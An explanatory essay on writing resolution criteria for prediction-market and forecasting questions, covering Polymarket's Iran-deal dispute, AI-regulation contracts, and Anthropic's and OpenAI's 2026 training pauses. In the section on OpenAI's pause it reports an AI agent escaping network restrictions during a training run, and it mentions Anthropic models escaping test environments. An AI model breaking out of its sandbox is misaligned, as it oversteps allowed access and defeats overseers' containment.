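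On 14 June 2026 President Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two sides had finalised a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, called the memorandum an interim agreement. Someone proposed Yes for the 15 June contract, others challenged it, and the question went to a vote.

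The voters chose Yes. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports trading of $177.37 million on the 15 June contract and $478.91 million across all dates. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and that all seven voted Yes. Aganihu also linked bets on Yes to at least three wallets that had voted Yes.

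Seven wallets had enough voting power to decide the result, but they probably didn't change it. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported during the vote that more than 99% of voting power had gone to Yes. If that share held until voting ended, about 98% of the power outside the seven wallets also went to Yes. But smaller voters may have followed larger ones, so this does not show that they all read the rules the same way.

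The ruling is defensible. The memorandum called the end of fighting "permanent", and the 60 days applied to the negotiations. Critics told Ynet that no written agreement was public by 15 June and that the official signing came only on 17 June, but the rules did not require a signature if both governments had confirmed the deal. The critics' better argument is that the governments hadn't clearly confirmed it. Trump posted that a deal was complete, not that it ended hostilities for good, and Aganihu says that Iran backtracked before the deadline. On 17 June Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". That remark came too late to affect the 15 June contract, and it concerns what Trump might do, not the memorandum's terms.

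A group of losing traders has threatened to sue. Polymarket did not respond to their complaints, according to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, an English version of the same report.

### Announce, agree, sign

Polymarket ran other contracts on the same diplomacy, and each verb set a different test.

| Verb in the contract | What it required | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | Public word of a deal | 14 June |
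| Agree | A signed text, or clear confirmation from both governments | By 15 June, according to the vote |
| Sign | Signatures from both sides, electronic ones included | By 15 June, judging by the price |
| Physically sign | Signatures by hand from both sides | Trump signed on 17 June |
| Reach a final deal | A later signed text on the nuclear programme and other topics | Not by mid-August |

Struct (2026), a site that tracks trading, copied two market pages that give rules for signing. One counts "officially issued electronic signatures", while the other, copied after the announcement, excludes them. Even news reports used "sign" loosely. Ynet wrote that the two countries signed the memorandum on 14 June, but later in the same article it dated the official signing to 17 June.

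"Announce" is the easiest of these verbs to satisfy, because a government can announce a deal whose text nobody has seen. If a question uses "agree", its rules need to define what counts as agreement. "Sign" is the least ambiguous, but only if the rules specify who must sign, what kind of signature counts and which text they must sign. A question on an AI agreement between two governments could ask: "Before 1 January 2028, will the United States and China publish a written commitment on the testing of AI models that representatives of both have signed, by hand or electronically?" The criteria should also state whether a memorandum that calls for further negotiations counts, because diplomats often sign one before a final agreement.

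Another Polymarket dispute was about evidence that arrives after a deadline. Traders had bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. The Block reports that the company disclosed a sale in a regulatory filing after the deadline, and traders argued that the sale had happened in time. UMA voters still chose No, in a dispute that The Defiant valued at $85 million. Secret AI deliverables raise the same problem, so a question about one should specify whether proof that arrives after the deadline counts.

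### What a price near settlement measures

*Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) points out that Polymarket keeps contracts open to trade during a dispute, so traders can bet on how the voters will rule. Trading in the Iran contracts totaled $345 million when the dispute began and $478.91 million in the end. If both totals cover the same contracts, 28% of the trading came after the dispute had begun. By then, the price of the 15 June contract measured little except the expected ruling.

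The expected ruling also affects the price long before that. As with forecasts about secret deliverables, the price combines the chance of the event with the chance that the resolver accepts it. A price of 45 cents could mean a 50% chance of an agreement that voters would accept 90% of the time, or a 90% chance of one that they would accept half the time. The difference matters a lot to a reader who wants to know about the diplomacy, but they can't work it out from the price alone.

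Around 12 June, Struct's listing of related contracts implied a 16% chance of a permanent peace deal by 15 June, a 41% chance of one by 30 June, and about a 54% chance that the two countries would sign any written agreement by 22 June. Part of the difference between the 41% and 54% figures reflects doubt about whether a signed agreement would be permanent.

### Contracts on AI regulation in 2026

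At least two exchange contracts in 2026 covered whether the United States would regulate AI by law. The table compares them with a Metaculus question on a similar subject.

| Contract or question | What counts as Yes | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: AI regulation becomes law in 2026 | A law that forbids products using large language models, limits how developers train or use them, or restricts trade in them with other countries | 32% in March, 17% on 3 June |
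| Polymarket: US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | A bill "signed into federal law" with at least one listed provision, such as a ban on creating or releasing certain systems, or limits on training or use | 9% on 3 June |
| Metaculus: AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | A law or an executive order that puts a new safety requirement on developers | 21% in late July |

Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives the wording and March price of the Kalshi contract, and Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gives the same details for the Polymarket contract. The June prices come from *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, both on ClearMarket, a site that compares the exchanges.

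On 3 June, market prices implied a 17% chance on Kalshi and a 9% chance on Polymarket that Congress would pass an AI law. A trader could have bought No on Kalshi and Yes on Polymarket for about 92 cents in total, and collected $1 if both contracts resolved the same way. But if a law had satisfied only Kalshi's rules, the trader would have lost the full 92 cents. Under those rules, a ban on exporting AI software to a particular country counts if it covers large language models, but it might not count as an "AI safety bill" on Polymarket. The price gap may also mean little, because Kalshi's contract had traded only $31 in the previous day and about $7,100 since it opened.

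Both headlines suggest a broader or weightier law than the rules require. Polymarket's listed provisions include a restriction on using AI in certain applications, such as interacting with customers. A narrow law against chatbots in one industry could therefore qualify, even though few people would call it an AI safety law.

The phrase "signed into federal law" could also cause disputes, because a US bill can become law without the president's signature or over a veto. Under Polymarket's rules for a different set of contracts, reproduced in Accrue's *Which bills will become law in 2026?*, both routes count and a pocket veto, in which a bill lapses unsigned after Congress adjourns, resolves No. Polymarket's contract ends on 31 December 2026, while Kalshi's rules accept a law "by Jan 1, 2027", so the outcome for a bill signed on New Year's Day could be disputed.

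The previous year's contract had already faced a borderline case, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* summarised the test as a law "regulating AI (for example, banning them", where "them" is probably left over from an earlier reference to large language models. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, which seems to list the same contract, does refer to large language models and includes a note that the Act did not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also excluded the Act, but a trader who had read only Kalshi's shorter summary could reasonably have expected a Yes.

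Anyone who quotes such a price should first read the full rules and find which legal instrument counts, since that detail decided Kalshi's debt market. They should then check for clarifications issued after trading began and find out who settles the contract. General descriptions of an exchange aren't always enough to establish this. Under Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but ClearMarket lists only "whitelisted proposers" for the AI safety contract. They should also check whether a proposal or dispute is already open, because the price then mostly reflects the expected ruling.

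The amount traded is worth reporting alongside the price. Market prices are hard to beat on average, but a few hundred dollars can move a thin market, and some traders may have inside knowledge. An accurate sentence about the Kalshi contract would be: "On 3 June 2026, traders on Kalshi put a 17% chance on a federal law restricting large language models by 1 January 2027, in a market with about $7,100 in total trading."

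## Anthropic's 2026 training delay: a question set written from scratch

People find the flaws in disputed contracts after betting on them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced commitments whose outcomes were still open in early December, so a question writer can look for the flaws in advance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the commitments as "steps which we hope to formalize over time" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed a law to slow the development of the most capable models.

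### What Anthropic promised

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" and now planned to start in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei added that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

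CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic had also "paused the general release of new frontier models" (its most capable ones) "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". These classifiers detect and block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic's last promise was to adopt a waiting period "as an experiment". For 14 days after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the full passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

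| Promise | Vague terms | Event to observe | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | "pretraining", "next model", "at least six weeks" | The training run starts | Staff, and outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Release pause | "general release", "new frontier models", "improve" | A new model goes on sale; the filters reach the company's standard | Anyone can see the sale, but only insiders can judge the filters |
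| 14-day wait | "as an experiment", "after training", "research aimed at improving" | Staff hold back from using a new model | Staff and outside evaluators |

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed safe development was possible. This commitment makes a poor forecasting question because the public cannot observe a change of belief.

### The training delay: a failed draft and its repair

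A writer in a hurry might have posted this on the day of the announcement:

"Will Anthropic pause its latest AI model for at least six weeks? Resolves Yes if credible media report that it has."

Amodei wrote about the delay in the past tense, so a literal resolver could have answered Yes within hours. The media also disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. ABC News' headline was *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but CyberScoop opened its report with a six-week pause in the model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay and the release pause in consecutive sentences as if they were one decision, and the headline of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, mentions only the release. If Anthropic started training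 in January and released nothing until May, or did the reverse, a resolver could find credible reports supporting either answer.

Outsiders can't measure whether the delay is "at least six weeks" because Anthropic has not said on which day in November it had meant to begin. A run planned for 2 November would already be six weeks late on 14 December, before January. A run planned for 30 November could start on 4 January and be only five weeks late. The question should therefore depend on the month in which training starts.

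The question should ask about compliance, since Anthropic has already announced the delay and is not required to publish a document. The company is the obvious source, and its statements carry some weight because it is now listed on the Nasdaq, where investors can sue over false ones. METR, SecureBio and Accenture offer a second source, since CyberScoop reports that they have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. METR had already published findings about the company in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), so it may well publish more.

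The main risk is silence. If a yes/no question resolves No whenever nobody says anything, forecasters will confuse a quiet company with a dishonest one. A multiple-choice question avoids this:

"By 1 July 2027, what will the public record show about when Anthropic began pretraining the model it had delayed?"

- The options are: before January 2027; in January 2027; in February 2027 or later, or not yet; no qualifying statement.
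- The model is the one whose pretraining Amodei described as delayed on 30 November 2026, whatever its eventual name. If Anthropic replaces it with another model, the replacement counts.
- Pretraining begins when Anthropic starts the run that produces the model's initial weights. Preparing data does not count. A smaller trial run counts only if the final model builds on its weights.
- A qualifying statement names the month and appears after training has started. A statement made in February or later that training has not started also qualifies.
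- The statement must come from Anthropic, from an outside evaluator with access to its systems, or from internal documents that two established news organisations have authenticated. If they conflict, the evaluator outranks the documents, and the documents outrank the company.
- All dates follow Pacific Time. The resolver checks on 1 July 2027 and saves a copy of the statement.

The next step is to test the question's wording against unusual outcomes. If Anthropic starts a "trial" on 15 December, likes the result and keeps going, the question resolves to "before January" under the clause on trial runs. Without the replacement clause, the question would resolve to "not yet" if the company shelved the planned model and started a different one before Christmas, even though Anthropic had not waited. An executive might also say in March, "We kept to our schedule." That names no month, so the question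 would resolve to "no qualifying statement" unless a more specific statement appeared. This loses some information, but the resolver doesn't have to interpret a vague remark.

The date training starts cannot show what Anthropic would have done without the pledge. In the comments under the LessWrong post that reproduced the passage, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. The clause on authenticated documents allows for evidence from a whistleblower, but an answer of "In January" would mean only that Anthropic kept to the date.

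### The release pause

Outsiders can see a release on the day it happens, but the promise allows one as soon as the filters "improve", and Anthropic decides when they have, so almost any release could be consistent with the promise. Two linked questions work better than one because they separate the release from the evidence that the filters improved.

"Will Anthropic put a new frontier model on general release before 1 July 2027?"

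- A new frontier model is one that Anthropic first offers after the question opens and describes as more capable overall than every model it had on general release that day. If Anthropic makes no such comparison, the capability index named in the question when it opened decides.
- General release means that any adult in the United States can use the model, free or paid, without applying for approval. Access for staff, testers or selected organisations does not count.
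- The model must stay available for seven days in a row, beginning before the deadline. A later withdrawal changes nothing.
- The source is Anthropic's website, with archived copies and the price lists of cloud companies that sell its models as fallbacks.

"If so, will Anthropic publish evidence by the day of release that its misuse filters have improved?"

- The evidence must compare the new model's filters with those on an earlier Anthropic model, using the same test for both.
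- It must give at least two figures, the share of dangerous requests that the filters block and the share of harmless requests that they block by mistake. The first must have risen, and the second must not have risen by more than a tenth.
- If no new frontier model reaches general release before 1 July 2027, the question is void.

The second figure is needed because a filter that blocks everything would catch every dangerous request, and a company could truthfully call that an improvement. The seven-day rule covers a launch that Anthropic reverses after a day because of a fault. It also covers government intervention, a realistic possibility after the Commerce Department's directive led the company to suspend two models in June. In that case a No would be correct, although readers would learn nothing about the filters from it.

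Suppose a forecaster gives the release a 60% chance and gives the evidence a 70% chance if there is a release. Together these imply

- 40%: no release;
- 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%: a release with evidence;
- 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%: a release without evidence.

Critics would care most about the 18%, but someone who saw only the release question would find it mixed in with the 42%.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic gave the wait a precise length but left almost everything else about it vague. Training has no obvious end date, because companies often keep adjusting a model after the main run. "The frontier of capabilities" could mean Anthropic's own best model or the whole industry's, and if a rival is ahead, a new Anthropic model might not advance the industry's. Using a model to write safety software could speed up capabilities research, since the same engineers and code often serve both. Because Amodei called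 the wait an experiment, Anthropic can end it without breaking its word.

Defining each term in the criteria would be pointless, because no outside resolver could apply the definitions. It is better to leave that to someone who can see the computer logs:

"By 1 January 2028, what will an outside evaluator have reported about Anthropic's 14-day wait?"

- The options are: Anthropic observed it for every model checked; Anthropic broke it at least once; Anthropic ended the wait before any evaluator reported; no finding.
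- An outside evaluator is an organisation that Anthropic does not own and that has access to its internal systems, such as METR.
- The report must be public and cover at least one model that Anthropic finished training after 30 November 2026. The evaluator decides what "after training" and "capabilities research" mean.
- If evaluators disagree, any reported breach that Anthropic has not rebutted in detail within 30 days counts as a breach.
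- If no qualifying report appears and Anthropic has not announced an end to the wait, the answer is "no finding".

The most likely way to get around the promise would be to use an unfinished version of the model. Staff could work with a nearly complete version for weeks before training formally ended, then observe the full 14 days. The evaluator could report this as compliance, and the question would resolve according to that report. A stricter question could count the 14 days from the first day staff use any version for research, but it would test a different promise from the one Anthropic made.

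Outsiders can check something else without help, which is whether Anthropic writes the wait into its formal policies, as Amodei hoped:

"How many days of waiting will Anthropic's published safety policies require on 1 January 2028?"

- The days run from the end of a model's training to its first permitted use in capabilities research. If the rules vary, the shortest period for Anthropic's most capable models counts.
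- Only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework and documents that replace them count. Essays and interviews do not.
- If none of them requires a wait, the answer is 0. The resolver uses a copy archived on the day.

### The same tests on OpenAI's pause

In September OpenAI paused some of its own work, which was just as hard for outsiders to check. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

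| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI publishes a post on pacing its work | The post |
| 20 September | The agent escapes and OpenAI stops the run | Nothing yet |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the escape and the wider pause | OpenAI's report |
| 1 October | The pause ends | OpenAI's own later account |

The pause lasted 11 days by the dates OpenAI later gave in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the public knew about it for at most the last six. 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid developer services continued as usual, so users could not have detected the pause from the products.

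Small differences in wording would have changed the answers here too. "Will OpenAI resume training its most capable models by 15 October?" resolves Yes based on the company's statement, but "Will OpenAI resume the run that it stopped on 20 September?" resolves No, because the newspaper reports that OpenAI planned to start a new run instead. A question on the length of the pause would need to say whether the pause started when OpenAI stopped the first run on 20 September or when it later decided to stop the others. A resolver could also settle a question about the second pause using OpenAI's post about the first, because the newspaper gives the September report the title *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which is the title of the 18 August post.

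The two companies' commitments are about equally suited to forecasting questions. OpenAI's condition for restarting was more specific, since it named a repair and a round of tests, but outsiders could see neither. Anthropic named a month in advance, which gives forecasters a date, but it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied. Anthropic had also held back training before November. According to the same newspaper, it found three cases in the summer of its models escaping test environments, and responded by moving about 150 engineers to security and reliability and suspending non-essential training. The question "Will Anthropic pause any training in 2026?" might therefore have resolved yes before Amodei's essay.

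OpenAI eventually published an end date, which gives a crude starting point for Anthropic. Since one company out of one disclosed, a forecaster could use Laplace's rule of succession and start with a 67% chance that the training question gets a dated answer. Most of that should go to January and a little to later months. "Before January" should get perhaps 2%, because a company that broke such a public promise would be unlikely to announce it.

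### How the questions work together

| Question | Checked on | Answer if nobody says anything |
|---|---|---|
| When did pretraining begin? | 1 July 2027 | No qualifying statement |
| Is a new frontier model on general release? | 1 July 2027 | No |
| If so, did evidence of better filters come with it? | Day of release | No |
| What did an evaluator report about the 14-day wait? | 1 January 2028 | No finding |
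| How many days of waiting do the policies require? | 1 January 2028 | 0 |

A single question such as "Will Anthropic keep its November promises?" would force a resolver to weigh the promises against each other. The set can show, for example, that Anthropic started training in January and released a model with good evidence, but never let anyone report on the delay. It also separates the answers anyone can check (the release, the evidence and the policies) from those that depend on disclosure by company insiders.

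The earlier answers help with the later ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic is equally likely to be an open company, which allows a given disclosure 90% of the time, or a guarded one, which allows it 30% of the time. The chance of an evaluator's report is then 60%. If July arrives without a word on when training began, the chance that the company is the open kind falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

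and the chance of a report on the wait falls to 0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 30% ≈ 38%. A forecaster who treated the two questions as unrelated would still be at 60%.

### When the promiser controls the answer

Anthropic decides when to train, when to release and what to tell the public, so it controls both the events and most of the evidence. It has commercial reasons to look careful. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. It also has reasons to hurry, because customers and investors want new models. A forecaster should consider both and expect a company to announce a kept promise sooner than a broken one.

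Anthropic's employees pose a separate difficulty, because hundreds of them may know on the first day that a large training run has begun, months before any resolver does. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made a similar point about an Anthropic prediction that AI would soon be able to automate AI research. It said that staff at AI companies could judge the outcome fairly easily, but public evidence might lag if companies kept their strongest models to themselves.

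On a platform without money, insiders who forecast make the crowd more accurate but the ranking unfair. On an exchange, they take other traders' money. In 2026 Polymarket banned betting by people who can influence the outcome. For the training question, that plainly covers Amodei and the managers who schedule the run. It should also cover the security staff whose findings could extend the delay, and the evaluators, who cannot change the start date but whose report could settle the question. An engineer who only knows the start date has no influence over it, so a platform also needs to ban trading on confidential information. Both bans are hard to enforce where traders are identified only by digital wallets. A forecasting platform without payouts seems better for a question like this one, where few people are informed and a single company controls the outcome.

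A public forecast can also change what it predicts. If the crowd gave the release question 90% and the evidence question 20%, journalists would ask Anthropic about its filters, and the company might publish figures it would otherwise have kept private. The public would benefit, but forecasters whose 20% was reasonable when they gave it would score badly. The company could also read the criteria and publish exactly two flattering figures from an easy test. Question writers can reduce this risk by naming the test in advance, if a suitable one exists. Amodei relies on a similar effect when he argues that responsible companies put pressure on their rivals through "market-like forces".

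### Whether the delay is long enough

Most of the criticism has concerned the size of the measures, not whether Anthropic keeps them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model suggests that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

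The group rates the 14-day wait more highly. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the rapid progress the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström, a critic who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculated a longer delay. He assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control and no progress during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He still found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

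No resolver could determine which estimate is right, because nobody will observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. A writer can still ask about size by comparing Anthropic's wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends the law require. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and the question on days of waiting in the company's policies would show whether it reaches that range. An answer of 14 would mean that Anthropic had formalised its promise without lengthening the wait, and 60 or more would mean that it had adopted the standard it wants for everyone.
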